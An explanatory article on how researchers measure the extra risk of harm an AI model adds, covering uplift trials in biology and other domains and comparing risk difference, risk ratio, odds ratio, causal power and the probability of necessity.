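# Measuring how much an AI model adds to the risk of harm: difference, ratio, attributable fraction and probability of necessity

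## What does it mean to say that an AI model raises the risk of harm?

Large language models are the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. They can explain chemistry, write software and help plan a project, and most people use them for ordinary purposes. Someone who wants to build a weapon or break into a company's network can use them too. AI companies, governments and independent researchers have spent several years trying to measure how much the models help such a person. They usually call that help *uplift*, meaning how much having the model increases an actor's ability or chance to cause harm.

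It is hard to determine how much harm is due to a model. In September 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, said it had blocked scientists who used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons development*. Suppose some of them did mean harm. They already had scientific training, and without Claude they might have got just as far, a little less far, or nowhere. A company's logs record what its users asked and what the model replied, but not what the same users would have managed with a search engine. Uplift is the difference between what users achieve with the model and what they would have achieved without it, which has to be estimated because it did not happen.

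### What the model adds

Without AI models, a would-be attacker still has textbooks, search engines, online forums and perhaps accomplices. *Marginal risk* is the risk that a model adds beyond the risk from these existing resources. Kapoor and colleagues (2024) built a framework around this idea in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, a study of models that anyone can download and run. An analyst using the framework names the threat, describes the risk and defences that exist without the model, and then presents evidence of what the model changes. The analyst then estimates how easily defenders could respond and states the uncertainties. By this standard, a model that repeats facts about pathogens from Wikipedia adds little risk, because its user could have read them there. Kapoor and colleagues did see a new risk from models that people have adapted to make sexual images of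 particular individuals.

Kapoor and colleagues also checked seven published studies of misuse against the framework. Four, including the ones on biosecurity and cybersecurity, contained no evidence of marginal risk because they did not include the comparison. They did not conclude that those studies were flawed or the dangers imaginary.

How much uplift a model gives also depends on the attacker and the task, so nobody can say how large it is until both are specified. A *threat model* describes who attacks, with what resources, by which steps and to what end. *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, gives two examples: help with known chemical weapons for people of low or moderate skill, and help with novel biological weapons for people of high skill. A model could greatly help an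 amateur who gets stuck on basic chemistry and be nearly useless to a professional. The reverse could also be true, if only the professional knows what to ask. Romero-Severson and colleagues (2025) argue in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* that the notion of uplift should follow from an explicit risk model.

In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) specified the attacker, the harm and the tools available without the model before running a large study at Amazon. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) Their attacker has some minimal technical education and aims to cause at least 100 casualties. Without the model, the attacker has public tools such as a search engine.

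The word "uplift" has caused some confusion, and *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists conflicting uses of it. Researchers at RAND, a policy research institute, have used it for any improvement in human performance that comes from access to AI. The UK's AI Safety Institute has reserved it for help to bad actors with harmful tasks, and OpenAI has used it for the improvement of one model version over another, which involves no human. The word also suggests a rise, although people in a trial may do no better with the model, or may do worse.

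### Why a dangerous answer is not yet uplift

The easiest way to test a model is to ask it dangerous questions and grade the answers. Developers do this with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions, and with red teaming, in which experts try to get the model to produce harmful material. On several biology benchmarks, the leading models already score above human experts, but this does not by itself show that anyone with a chatbot now has an expert's abilities.

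People have to get the knowledge out of a model before they can use it, and they don't always do this well. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices access to models for computer-based biology problems, with up to 13 hours per task. The novices with models beat the expert scores on several benchmarks. But the models often did better alone than the novices did using them, and in those cases the novices were not drawing on the models' full ability.

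The person then has to use the knowledge. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) put novices into a real laboratory and gave some of them models and the rest only the internet. Of the 77 people with models, 4 completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without. Gupta and colleagues found a similar result for written attack plans. Plans that people made with the model were sometimes rated equal to an expert's instructions, but the researchers confirmed a material gain over public tools only in the radiological domain, one of the four they tested.

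Benchmark scores still matter, and the laboratory result is already becoming outdated. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) and their colleagues re-examined the transcripts and notebooks from that trial. They found that the mid-2025 models had often given wrong advice, even on steps that required no manual skill, and that 2026 models no longer make several of those mistakes. They think a new trial could well find more uplift. Bad advice was part of what held the novices back in 2025, probably along with a lack of hands-on skill.

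### How an uplift trial works

An *uplift trial* compares how well people with and without the model perform a task that stands in for a harmful one. Researchers use a stand-in because they cannot ask volunteers to build a real weapon. The people without the model form the *control arm*, and researchers use their results to estimate what would have happened anyway.

The trial by Hong and colleagues is a good example. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and gave them eight weeks to work on five tasks without human guidance. One group could use the internet and the leading models of the time from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The control group had only the internet, and the researchers blocked AI models on its laptops. Assessors judged success without knowing which group a participant was in.

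The study assigned volunteers to the two groups by chance, which is called *randomisation*. If the volunteers had chosen for themselves, the keenest or most technically confident might have picked the AI group and done better even if the models were no help. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, both in traits the researchers measured and in traits nobody thought of. Any difference in results then comes from the models or from luck, and statistical tests help judge how much of it luck could explain.

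Even in a randomised trial, people in the control arm may secretly use a chatbot, or a company may update its model halfway through, so that early and late participants receive different treatments. In the laboratory trial, 4 of the 76 people in the control arm admitted occasionally using AI tools, but leaving them out did not change any of the conclusions.

Trial designs vary. Gupta and colleagues used three groups: one planned with the model from the start, one never used it, and one planned without it and then used it to revise their plan. This let them separate help in creating a plan from help in improving one. Trials also tend to be small. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 specialists about 16 such studies, on subjects from biology to software engineering. The studies ranged from under 20 participants to nearly 5,000, with a median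 of 110.

### The same person, with and without the model

*Statistics and Causal Inference* (Holland, 1986) defines the effect that a trial is meant to measure, starting with a single unit, such as one person attempting one task. Each unit has two *potential outcomes*, the result the person would get with the treatment and the result the same person would get without it. Here, Y1 is the outcome with the AI model and Y0 is the outcome without it, with success counted as 1 and failure as 0. The model's effect on that person is Y1 − Y0. It equals 1 if the person would succeed only with the model, 0 if the outcome would be the same either way, and −1 if the model misleads someone who would have succeeded alone.

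Nobody can observe both outcomes for the same person, which Holland called the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference. Letting the person try twice does not solve this problem, because the first attempt gives them experience that affects the second. Researchers can instead estimate an average across a group. Let p0 be the share of the group who would succeed if none of them had the model, and p1 the share who would succeed if all of them had it. A randomised trial estimates p0 from the control arm and p1 from the arm with the model.

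Holland also insisted that the effect of a cause is always relative to some alternative. "Without the model" could mean with only the internet, with last year's model, or with a competitor's product. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* documents that some companies have begun to use competitors' products as their baseline. Each baseline gives a different p0 and so a different uplift.

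### From two probabilities to a measure of uplift

In an invented example, 2 in 100 attempts succeed without the model and 6 in 100 succeed with it, so p0 is 0.02 and p1 is 0.06. We can express uplift from these two probabilities in several ways.

| Measure | Formula | Value here | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk difference | p1 − p0 | 4 percentage points | How many more attempts in every 100 succeed because of the model? |
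| Risk ratio | p1 / p0 | 3 | How many times as likely is success with the model? |
| Odds ratio | [p1 / (1 − p1)] / [p0 / (1 − p0)] | about 3.13 | By what factor do the odds of success grow? |
| Attributable fraction | (p1 − p0) / p1 | about 0.67 | What share of the successes among people with the model is in excess of what they would have had without it? |
| Causal power | (p1 − p0) / (1 − p0) | about 0.041 | Of the attempts that would otherwise have failed, what share does the model add to the successes? |
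| Probability of necessity | probability that Y0 = 0, among people who had the model and succeeded | 0.67 if the model never turns a would-be success into a failure, otherwise at least 0.67 | How likely is it that this particular success would not have happened without the model? |

The risk difference is a count of extra events. If 1,000 people of the same kind made an attempt, 20 would succeed without the model and 60 with it, so the model would account for 40 more successes. The risk difference is measured in percentage points, which are easily confused with percent. In this case the success rate rose by 4 percentage points, or 200 percent, and it would be wrong to write that it rose by 4 percent.

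The risk ratio leaves out how common success was to begin with. A rise from 2 in a million to 6 in a million also has a ratio of 3, so the same increase can seem alarming as a ratio but negligible as a difference.

Odds are successes divided by failures, so they are 2 to 98 without the model and 6 to 94 with it. Published trials often report odds ratios because common statistical methods produce them. When success is rare, the odds ratio is close to the risk ratio; here they are 3.13 and 3. The gap widens as success becomes more common, and a reader who mistakes an odds ratio for a risk ratio will then overstate the effect.

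The attributable fraction is the share of the six successes with the model that are extra. Two would be expected without the model, so four are extra, and 4/6 is about 0.67. The fraction equals 1 − 1/(risk ratio), so it contains the same information as the risk ratio. Causal power divides the same four extra successes by the 98 attempts in 100 that would have failed without the model, which gives about 0.041. The psychologist Patricia Cheng proposed and named this measure in a theory of how people judge the strength of causes.

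These quantities have other names in the literature. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, note that epidemiologists also call the risk difference "attributable risk", which is easy to confuse with the attributable fraction. Tian and Pearl call the fraction the excess risk ratio. They object to the usual label because the formula uses only observed frequencies, which don't justify attributing anything to a cause without two further assumptions. One is that the two groups are comparable, which randomisation ensures. The other is *monotonicity*, the assumption that the model never turns a would-be success into a failure, which has to be justified by knowledge of the case.

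All the values in the table are calculated as if p0 and p1 were known, but in practice they are estimated from few people. If these were the true rates, a trial of the median size, with 110 participants split evenly, would have on average about one success in the control arm and about three in the other. One more or one fewer success by chance would change every figure in the table.

### Groups and single cases

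Most of the measures describe a group, but the probability of necessity concerns a harm that has already happened. Philosophers make the same distinction between general causation ("smoking causes lung cancer") and actual causation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation* (1997) gives an example of actual causation in which Jill's heavy smoking caused her lung cancer. A general cause only has to make its effect more likely, so smoking causes lung cancer in this sense even though many smokers never get it and some people who have never smoked do.

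*The Probability of Causation* (Dawid, Musio and Murtas, 2017) illustrates the contrast with a headache. If Ann has a headache and wonders whether to take aspirin, she is asking about the effects of a cause, and she can learn most of what she wants to know from a good trial on other people. If she took aspirin and the headache went away, she may wonder whether the aspirin was responsible. She is then asking about the cause of an effect, and the same trial gives only indirect evidence about that.

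The same is true of the six successful attempts in the invented case. The trial establishes that there were four more than expected, but not which people succeeded because of the model. If the model also misled someone who would have succeeded alone, then more than four people succeeded because of it. *From Statistical Evidence to Evidence of Causality* (Dawid et al., 2013) showed that even the best possible trial data generally give only a range for the probability of causation in a single case.

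### Thresholds, and the decisions that need a number

Much of the demand for these numbers comes from *thresholds*, which are levels of capability or uplift at which a developer or a law requires stronger safeguards. Anthropic and OpenAI published the first company frameworks built on thresholds in late 2023, and more than a dozen other developers have followed. If a model reaches a threshold, the company must add protections or hold the model back until they are in place. According to the Frontier Model Forum, this approach suits dangers that have not appeared yet, because a company can decide in advance what would make it act, and so avoid adding heavy safeguards too early or noticing too late that it needs them. Amazon's framework refers to "material" uplift beyond public research and existing tools, so someone has to decide how much uplift counts as material.

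A developer with a finished model has to decide whether to release it. Gupta and colleagues report that their results informed Amazon's decisions on deployment and mitigation. If the developer does release the model, it must also choose safeguards, such as filters on certain topics or limits on who gets access. Each safeguard either costs money or makes the model refuse some honest users. Governments have a stake in both decisions. The EU's AI Act requires evaluations of the most advanced models, and laws in California and New York require developers to report publicly on their evaluations.

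Funders have to choose among risks. The Hewlett Foundation, for example, has given $3.4 million to a University of Virginia team to study how well benchmark scores track real laboratory capability, according to the UVA School of Data Science's *Hewlett Foundation Awards $3.4M to Study AI and Biosecurity Risks*. A funder weighing biological risks against cyber attacks needs to know more than the change in the probability of success, because expected harm is the number of attempts times the probability of success times the damage per success. A small uplift in a rare but enormous harm can therefore outweigh a large uplift in a common, minor one.

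After an attack, a court may have to decide whom to hold responsible for that particular attack. Tian and Pearl note that courts in cases about harmful exposures have often looked for a risk ratio above 2, because at that level, if the comparison is fair, the exposure was more likely than not necessary for the harm. The invented model has a ratio of 3 and would meet that test, even though 94 of every 100 people who used it failed.

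## Why do the measures rank the same cases differently?

For a single task, a reader can ask for both the risk ratio and the risk difference. But when a developer has measured several tasks and wants to know which one the model helps with most, the answer can depend on the measure.

In an invented example with three tasks, the model raises the share of people who succeed at task A, which is hard, from 1% to 5%. It raises the share from 40% to 70% on task B, and from 90% to 99% on task C, which is easy.

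| Measure | Task A (1% to 5%) | Task B (40% to 70%) | Task C (90% to 99%) | Order, largest first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk difference | 4 points | 30 points | 9 points | B, C, A |
| Risk ratio | 5 | 1.75 | 1.1 | A, B, C |
| Attributable fraction | 0.80 | 0.43 | 0.09 | A, B, C |
| Odds ratio | 5.2 | 3.5 | 11 | C, A, B |
| Causal power | 0.04 | 0.50 | 0.90 | C, B, A |

Each of the three tasks ranks first on at least one measure, and the risk ratio and causal power rank them in opposite orders. These are the true rates by stipulation, so small samples don't explain the disagreement, and a trial with a million participants would give much the same table.

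The measures disagree mostly because they divide the successes the model adds by different totals. In 100 attempts at task A, the model adds 4 successes. This is 4 out of 100 attempts (the risk difference), 4 out of the 5 successes (the attributable fraction), or 4 out of the 99 attempts that would have failed without the model (causal power). In 100 attempts at task C, the model adds 9 successes, which is a small part of the 99 successes but nearly all of the 10 attempts that would have failed.

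The odds ratio is the factor by which successes grow multiplied by the factor by which failures shrink. On task C, successes grow only by a factor of 1.1, but failures fall from 10 in 100 to 1 in 100, so the odds ratio is 1.1 × 10 = 11. On task A, successes grow by a factor of 5 while failures hardly change. Task B ranks last, with a moderate change in both.

### Which measures always agree

Philosophers and psychologists faced the same problem when they tried to measure how strong a cause is. *Probabilistic Measures of Causal Strength* (2011), by Fitelson and Hitchcock, surveys the formulas they had proposed, several of which are familiar measures under other names. The philosopher Ellery Eells's measure is the risk difference, and Cheng's is causal power. David Lewis's is the risk ratio in some versions of the list and the attributable fraction in others.

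The choice between versions of Lewis's measure does not affect the ranking. Two measures are *ordinally equivalent* if they put every possible pair of cases in the same order, which happens when one is an increasing function of the other. The attributable fraction is an increasing function of the risk ratio, so the two always rank cases the same way.

The statistician I. J. Good proposed the measure log[(1 − p0)/(1 − p1)], where the ratio is the factor by which failures shrink. Cheng's causal power is 1 minus the inverse of the same factor. On task B failures halve, so the factor is 2 and causal power is 1 − 1/2. Both measures rise with this factor, so they are ordinally equivalent, meaning they rank cases in the same order, as Fitelson and Hitchcock first noted.

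Measures that rank cases in the same order can still give very different impressions of how far apart the cases are. Risk ratios of 5, 50 and 500 correspond to attributable fractions of 0.80, 0.98 and 0.998. Someone who saw only the fractions could easily miss that the third ratio is ten times the second.

Patrick Suppes's measure is close to Eells's, but it subtracts everyone's success rate, rather than the rate among people without the model. The two measures always agree on whether a cause raises the probability of its effect, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, but they differ on how much. Suppes's figure equals the risk difference multiplied by the share of people who do not have the model. On task B, where the risk difference is 30 points, it would be 10 points if two-thirds of the participants had the model and 20 points if one-third did. Sprenger (2017), in *Foundations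 of a Probabilistic Theory of Causal Strength*, rejects the measure for this reason, arguing that the strength of a cause should not depend on how many people the researchers put in each arm.

### Ceilings, and what happens near zero

Success rates cannot exceed 100%, which limits some measures more than others. The risk ratio can be at most 1/p0, which is 100 on task A, 2.5 on task B and about 1.11 on task C, so the observed ratio of 1.1 on task C is close to the maximum. The risk difference can be at most 1 − p0, which is 99 percentage points on task A and 10 on task C. The attributable fraction has the same maximum.

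In a doctoral dissertation on causal explanation, Borner reports that Fitelson and Hitchcock call these limits "floor effects", because other causes have already raised the floor from which the new cause starts. In their survey, only causal power and Good's measure, which ranks cases the same way, have no floor effects. Causal power reaches 1 whenever everyone with the model succeeds, however many would have succeeded anyway, and is undefined only when p0 is already 1. The odds ratio has no ceiling either.

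On task C, only 10 people in 100 would have failed without the model, so it could have added at most 10 successes. This ceiling isn't necessarily a defect, because the risk difference correctly reflects how little room there was to improve. A ratio of 1.1 here isn't evidence that the model is bad at the task. If everyone already succeeds without help, a trial can't show whether the model is very capable or useless.

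When success without the model is very rare, the ratio has the opposite problem. Suppose 1% of people succeed with the model. If 1 in 10,000 would succeed without it, the risk ratio is 100. If only 1 in 100,000 would, the ratio is 1,000, but the risk difference barely changes, from 0.99 to 0.999 percentage points. A trial of a few hundred people could not distinguish those two baselines, so the ratio depends mostly on a number that nobody knows. If p0 is exactly zero, the ratio is undefined, and the attributable fraction is 1 whether the model helps one person in a million or everybody.

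For rare harms, causal power and the risk difference are nearly equal, because 1 − p0 is close to 1 when p0 is close to zero. An analyst studying an attack that hardly anyone could carry out therefore doesn't need to worry much about choosing between those two measures, but the choice between difference and ratio matters a great deal.

Real data on a rare harm show how the difference can be small while the attributable fraction is large. *Psychological and Normative Theories of Causal Power and the Probabilities of Causes* (Glymour, 2013) uses figures on childhood leukaemia in southern Utah, where fallout from nuclear tests in Nevada had reached some children more than others. There were 30 deaths in 691,300 person-years among children with high exposure and 16 in 590,100 among those with low exposure, where one person-year is one child followed for one year. These counts give rates of about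 4.3 and 2.7 deaths per 100,000 person-years. The difference is 1.6 per 100,000, which sounds negligible. But the attributable fraction is about 0.38, so if the comparison is fair, more than a third of the deaths among the highly exposed children were in excess of the number expected under low exposure.

### Counting failures instead of successes

Suppose task C is breaking into a company's network, and the attackers' success rate rises from 90% to 99%. The attackers would call this an improvement of a tenth. The company's security team measures the share of attacks it blocks, which has fallen from 10% to 1%, a loss of nine-tenths. Both groups have correctly computed a relative change from the same events.

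On task A, by contrast, successes grow fivefold while failures drop only from 99% to 95%, a relative fall of 4%. Ranking the three tasks by the relative fall in failures gives C (90%), B (50%), A (4%). These percentages are the causal power figures in the table, because causal power is also a relative measure, applied to failures.

The risk difference only changes sign under this relabelling, because 9 points more success is 9 points less failure. The odds ratio turns into its reciprocal, so 11 becomes 1/11 and the ranking stays the same. Sprenger treats a version of this property as desirable. His *causation–prevention symmetry* requires that the strength with which something causes an outcome be the negative of the strength with which it causes the outcome's absence. The risk ratio fails even a weaker version, which requires only that the ranking stay the same.

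Cheng gave prevention its own formula. As Glymour sets it out, if a cause makes the outcome less likely, its preventive power is the fall in probability divided by p0. If bad advice from a model cut success from 8% to 2%, its power to prevent success would be 6/8, or 0.75. The attributable fraction would be (0.02 − 0.08)/0.02, or −3, which cannot be a share. *Causal Confirmation Measures* (2023) proposes changing the attributable fraction from (R − 1)/R, where R is the risk ratio, to (R − 1)/max(R, 1). The value stays the same when the model helps and becomes −0.75 in the example, which matches Cheng's measure in size.

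### Causal power and the people who would have succeeded anyway

Causal power can seem an odd quantity to want, but it follows from a simple picture of how causes combine. There are two possible sources of success, the model and everything else. Each works or fails independently of the other, and either is enough. Engineers call this arrangement a *noisy-OR gate*, and Glymour showed that Cheng's theory tacitly relies on it. Let g be the probability that the model would be enough by itself. Then

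p1 = p0 + g − p0 × g,

where we subtract the last term so as not to count twice the people for whom both sources would have worked. Solving for g gives (p1 − p0)/(1 − p0), which is causal power.

On task B, g is 0.5. Out of 100 people, 40 would have succeeded without the model. The model would also have been enough for 20 of those 40, but this can't be seen in the results because all 40 would have succeeded anyway. Its effect is visible only among the other 60, where it turns 30 failures into successes. Dividing 30 by 60 instead of 100 corrects for the 40 people for whom the model could not make a difference.

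The attraction of g is that it might be a fixed property of the model, while p0 varies from one group to another. Borner describes an experiment by Liljeholm and Cheng (2007) that offers some evidence that people reason this way. Participants saw two drug trials with headache as a possible side effect, one testing medicine A alone and the other testing A together with medicine B. For one group, causal power was 0.75 in both trials while the risk difference rose from 25 to 75 points. For the other, the risk difference stayed at 25 points while causal power rose from 0.25 to 0.75. When asked whether medicine B caused headaches, 18 of 25 people in the constant-power group said no, compared with 5 of 25 in the constant-difference group. Most participants apparently expected causal power to stay the same unless a new cause was present.

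Borner regards this as a reason to use causal power for prediction, since people are fairly good at predicting from causes. But fifty people's intuitions about headaches are weak evidence about AI uplift. The assumption of independence also looks doubtful there, because someone with technical training is more likely to succeed alone and probably also more likely to get useful answers out of a model. Glymour notes that if an unobserved factor can block a cause from working, the cause's power can no longer be inferred from the success rates. In a laboratory, for example, a lack of hands-on skill could stop good advice from working.

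Tasks with several steps cause another problem, which Borner illustrates with an example that fits an attack well. Suppose an attacker needs a workable plan and then has an even chance of carrying it out. Other sources and the model would each, independently, supply a plan 80% of the time. Without the model, 80% of attackers have a plan and 40% succeed. With it, 96% have a plan and 48% succeed. The formula gives 0.08/0.60, or about 0.13, but the model's actual power to produce a success is 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.40. The formula is too low because it divides by the 60% who would have failed, when the model could only make a difference for the 20% who would have had no plan. To get the right answer, researchers would have to record how many people in the control arm reached the intermediate step.

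### The conditions that single out each measure

One way to choose between the measures is to set general conditions and see which formulas meet them. Sprenger starts from a requirement that nearly everyone accepts, that causal strength should depend only on the probability of the effect with the cause and its probability under some alternative. Raising the probability with the cause should never lower the strength, and raising the probability under the alternative should never increase it. He then proves a series of *representation theorems*, each showing that one further condition leaves only one measure, up to ordinal equivalence.

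| Further condition | What it leaves |
|---|---|
| Adding another outcome to the definition of the effect raises the strength if the cause makes that outcome more likely, lowers it if less likely, and otherwise changes nothing | Risk difference |
| Along a single chain of causes, the overall strength is the product of the strengths of the links | Risk difference |
| Requiring an unrelated event to happen as well does not change the strength | Risk ratio |
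| The same, but only for causes that prevent; and the more strongly something causes an outcome, the more strongly it prevents the outcome's absence | Causal power, with Cheng's separate formula for prevention |
| If a cause has equal strength for two independent effects, it has that strength for both together | A ratio of the logarithms of p0 and p1 |
| Two effects that always coincide when the cause is present get the same strength | p1 alone |

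Sprenger favours the risk difference, and the condition about adding outcomes shows why. Suppose the researchers on task A decide to count partial solutions as successes, and 30% of people produce one with or without the model. The success rates go from 1% and 5% to 31% and 35%. The model's contribution is the same as before, and the risk difference is still 4 points, but the ratio falls from 5 to 1.13 and causal power rises from 0.040 to 0.058. Sprenger's proof uses the fact that the 30% could have been any number, so causal strength can depend only on the difference between the two probabilities.

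For the condition on chains, suppose the model raises the chance of getting a workable plan from 20% to 60%, and having a plan raises the chance of success from 10% to 60%. Overall success then rises from 20% to 40%. The two differences are 0.4 and 0.5, and their product is the overall difference, 0.2. The two ratios are 3 and 6, and their product is 18, but the overall ratio is only 2. This property of differences helps when analysing an attack step by step, provided the model helps only through the plan. It is weaker as an argument for a unique measure, because Sprenger concedes that multiplication may not be the only sensible way to combine links and picks it partly for its simplicity.

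Borner has a different objection. The condition rules out Cheng's formula, but the formula gives the true causal power only in simple cases, as the example of the two-step attack showed. When causal power is calculated correctly, it does multiply along a chain, so the condition doesn't rule out causal power itself. But that calculation requires data on the intermediate steps. Anyone who has only two success rates can only use the formula, and Sprenger's criticism still applies to it.

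Sprenger argues against the ratio because it stays the same when an unrelated outcome is added to the effect. Rain in New York increases umbrella sales there and has no influence on whether FC Barcelona wins its next match. Yet the ratio makes rain just as strong a cause of "more umbrella sales and a Barcelona win" as of "more umbrella sales" alone. Sprenger worries that a doctor could be misled in the same way. A painkiller that has no effect on cholesterol has the same risk ratio for "headache relieved and cholesterol lowered" as for "headache relieved".

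This seems less absurd if the unrelated event is a later step that an attack has to get through. Suppose the police stop half of all people who complete task A, whether or not they used the model. The model then raises the rate of completed attacks from 0.5% to 2.5%. The risk difference has halved to 2 percentage points, which is right if we are counting attacks, but the ratio is still 5. An uplift trial usually covers only some of the steps, and the researchers rarely know how many attackers would fail at the others. They need that number to work out the final difference, but not the final ratio, as long as the remaining steps are equally hard for everyone who reaches them. For those researchers, the property that Sprenger objects to is a reason to report the ratio.

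### One measure or several?

Given the theorems, people who disagree about formulas are disagreeing about conditions, which they can weigh differently. Sprenger himself weighed them differently in an earlier draft, *Foundations for a Probabilistic Theory of Causal Strength* (2016), where he argued that no single measure can satisfy all the natural constraints. That is still true in the final version, where the risk difference fails the condition about unrelated events. His later case for a single measure depends on our willingness to drop that condition.

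He uses the risk difference as his default only for the question of how much the effect would change if we intervened on the cause, and he leaves aside responsibility for a particular event. In his example, a king drinks poisoned wine while a second, reliable assassin waits with a gun. The poison killed the king but hardly changed his chance of dying, so the risk difference is close to zero. Judged by p1 alone, however, the poison is a strong cause. A study of an AI model without a control arm measures only p1.

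Pluralists think there is no single quantity to measure. Comolatti and Hoel (2022), in *Causal emergence is widespread across measures of causation*, examined a dozen measures and found that they are built from a few related components. The two basic ones are how sufficient the cause is for the effect (p1) and how necessary it is (1 − p0). The risk difference, for example, is the sum of the two minus 1. They conclude that researchers don't have to agree on one measure, because the accepted ones behave so similarly. But the three tasks show that this similarity can't be relied on, because the risk ratio and causal power rank them in opposite orders even though both measures use the same two components.

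Borner's pluralism is more convincing because it doesn't depend on the measures agreeing. He argues that each one correctly measures its own kind of strength, and that we should choose by purpose, using the difference to decide whether to act and causal power to predict what will happen elsewhere. *Two interventionist modes of counterfactual evaluation for causal strength* (Lu, 2026) makes a related distinction between measures suited to a single case, which depend on what actually happened, and measures suited to general comparisons.

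Pluralism can be used to justify choosing the measure after seeing the results. A developer who wanted to play down task A could quote a rise of 4 percentage points, while a critic could quote a fivefold increase. Sprenger's rule that any measure other than the difference needs a special justification offers some protection, if people state the justification before the trial.

There is a good case for using the risk difference to decide which task to protect first, even without the theorems. Suppose 1,000 people attempt each task, a success does equal damage on all three, and a safeguard would remove the model's help completely. The safeguard would prevent 300 successes on task B, 90 on task C and 40 on task A. No other measure in the table ranks the tasks in that order. But suppose an attack has already happened and investigators want to know whether it would have succeeded without the model.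 The excess share of successes is 80% on task A, 43% on task B and 9% on task C, whereas the risk difference would wrongly put task B first.

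## How likely is it that a given harm would not have happened without the model?

After an attack, investigators may know that the attacker had the model and succeeded, but they don't know whether the same person would have succeeded without it. The probability of necessity is the chance that this person would have failed without the model. Analysts often use the attributable fraction to estimate it, but the two are guaranteed to be equal only if the model never causes someone to fail who would have succeeded without it. If the model sometimes does, even a perfect trial gives only a range for the probability of necessity, and for hard tasks that range can be too wide to be useful.

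### Four types of people

Everyone who might attempt a task belongs to one of four types, depending on whether they would succeed with the model and whether they would succeed without it. Suppose 55% of people in a trial succeed without the model and 69% succeed with it. Both populations below would produce these results.

| Type | Share | Population 1 | Population 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeds either way | a | 55% | 24% |
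| Succeeds only with the model | h (helped) | 14% | 45% |
| Succeeds only without the model | d (derailed) | 0% | 31% |
| Fails either way | n | 31% | 0% |

In population 1, the model helps 14 people in 100 succeed and causes nobody to fail. In population 2, it helps 45 succeed and causes 31 to fail. We can't tell these populations apart from the trial, because we see each participant's outcome either with the model or without it, never both. Someone who succeeds with the model might have succeeded anyway, and someone who fails with it might have failed anyway or might have been misled by it.

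In symbols, p1 = a + h and p0 = a + d, and the four shares add up to 1. That makes three equations for four unknowns. Recruiting more people gives more precise estimates of p0 and p1 but doesn't add a fourth equation.

The probability of necessity is h/p1, the share of helped people among everyone who succeeds with the model. It is 14/69, or about 0.20, in population 1 and 45/69, or about 0.65, in population 2.

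### The range that a trial allows

No population that fits these results can have a probability of necessity below 0.20 or above 0.65. Subtracting the equation for p0 from the one for p1 gives p1 − p0 = h − d. Since d can't be negative, h must be at least p1 − p0. It can't be larger than p1, because everyone of this type succeeds with the model, or larger than 1 − p0, because everyone of this type fails without it. Dividing these limits by p1 gives the bounds that Tian and Pearl published in 2000:

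max(0, (p1 − p0)/p1) ≤ probability of necessity ≤ min(1, (1 − p0)/p1)

They found the bounds by linear programming, a method for finding the smallest and largest values of a quantity under given constraints. Here, the constraints require the mix of types to fit the data. The bounds are *sharp*, meaning nobody can narrow them without more data or assumptions.

An investigator who has only the two success rates therefore can't say whether the model was more likely than not necessary, because the range from 0.20 to 0.65 includes values below and above 0.5.

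Sampling error widens the range further. If the invented trial had 100 people in each arm, the 95% confidence interval for the risk difference would run from about 1 to 27 percentage points. The true lower bound on the probability of necessity, estimated at 0.20, could then be close to zero.

The calculation also assumes that the attacker resembles the people in the trial. *Individual Causation with Biased Data* (2023) applies the same bounds to an imaginary man named Anders, and requires data on people similar enough to him that their success rates apply to him too. It also requires no confounding, meaning that people with the exposure were otherwise comparable to people without it.

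Real attackers choose whether to use a model, and the more capable ones may choose it more often. Tian and Pearl show how to correct for this by combining a trial with records of what people did when they were free to choose. Suppose half of all attackers use the model, and 60% of the users succeed but only 20% of the non-users. Comparing these two rates gives an attributable fraction of 0.67. Suppose a trial then finds that 35% of the whole group would succeed if nobody had the model. The non-users succeed 20% of the time, so the users must have had a 50% chance without the model for the average to be 35%. The model therefore raised the users' success rate only from 50% to 60%, and their probability of necessity is between 0.17 and 0.83. This method requires records of how many people tried and failed, however, and nobody has good ones for rare attacks.

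### When the model makes no difference on average

Suppose 5% of people succeed in each arm. The lower bound is 0 because p1 − p0 is 0. The formula for the upper bound gives 0.95/0.05 = 19, so the bound is capped at 1. The probability of necessity could therefore be anything from 0 to 1.

This can happen even in a trial where the model had no average effect, because different populations can produce the same results. In one population, 5 people in 100 succeed with or without the model and 95 never succeed, so no success depends on the model. In another, 5 succeed only with the model, 5 succeed only without it and 90 never succeed. Every success with the model then depends on it, but it also causes failure for the 5 who would have succeeded without it. The eight-week laboratory trial with novices had nearly these results, with low success in both arms.

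The upper bound is 1 whenever p0 and p1 add up to 100% or less, which they nearly always do on a hard task. Only the lower bound is then informative, and it can be very informative if the risk ratio is large. If the model raises the success rate from 0.01% to 1%, the probability of necessity is at least 0.99, because people who could have succeeded alone make up at most 1% of those who succeed with the model.

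### Does AI help ever make people fail?

If the model derails nobody, an assumption called monotonicity, then d is zero and h equals p1 − p0. The probability of necessity is then (p1 − p0)/p1, which is the attributable fraction, 0.20 in the invented trial. Epidemiologists call this assumption "no prevention" because it means the exposure never protects anyone from the disease.

The main reason to think monotonicity might hold is that people can ignore advice. Someone with the model can still use a search engine, and a skilled user may recognise a wrong answer and disregard it. But a novice often can't tell which answers are wrong, and the models in the laboratory trial often gave wrong ones. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* reports an allegation of the same kind of failure outside the field of attacks. A Florida pastor claims that ChatGPT's inaccurate medical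 advice led him to delay care until he suffered a massive pulmonary embolism. If that is true, he would have done better without the model.

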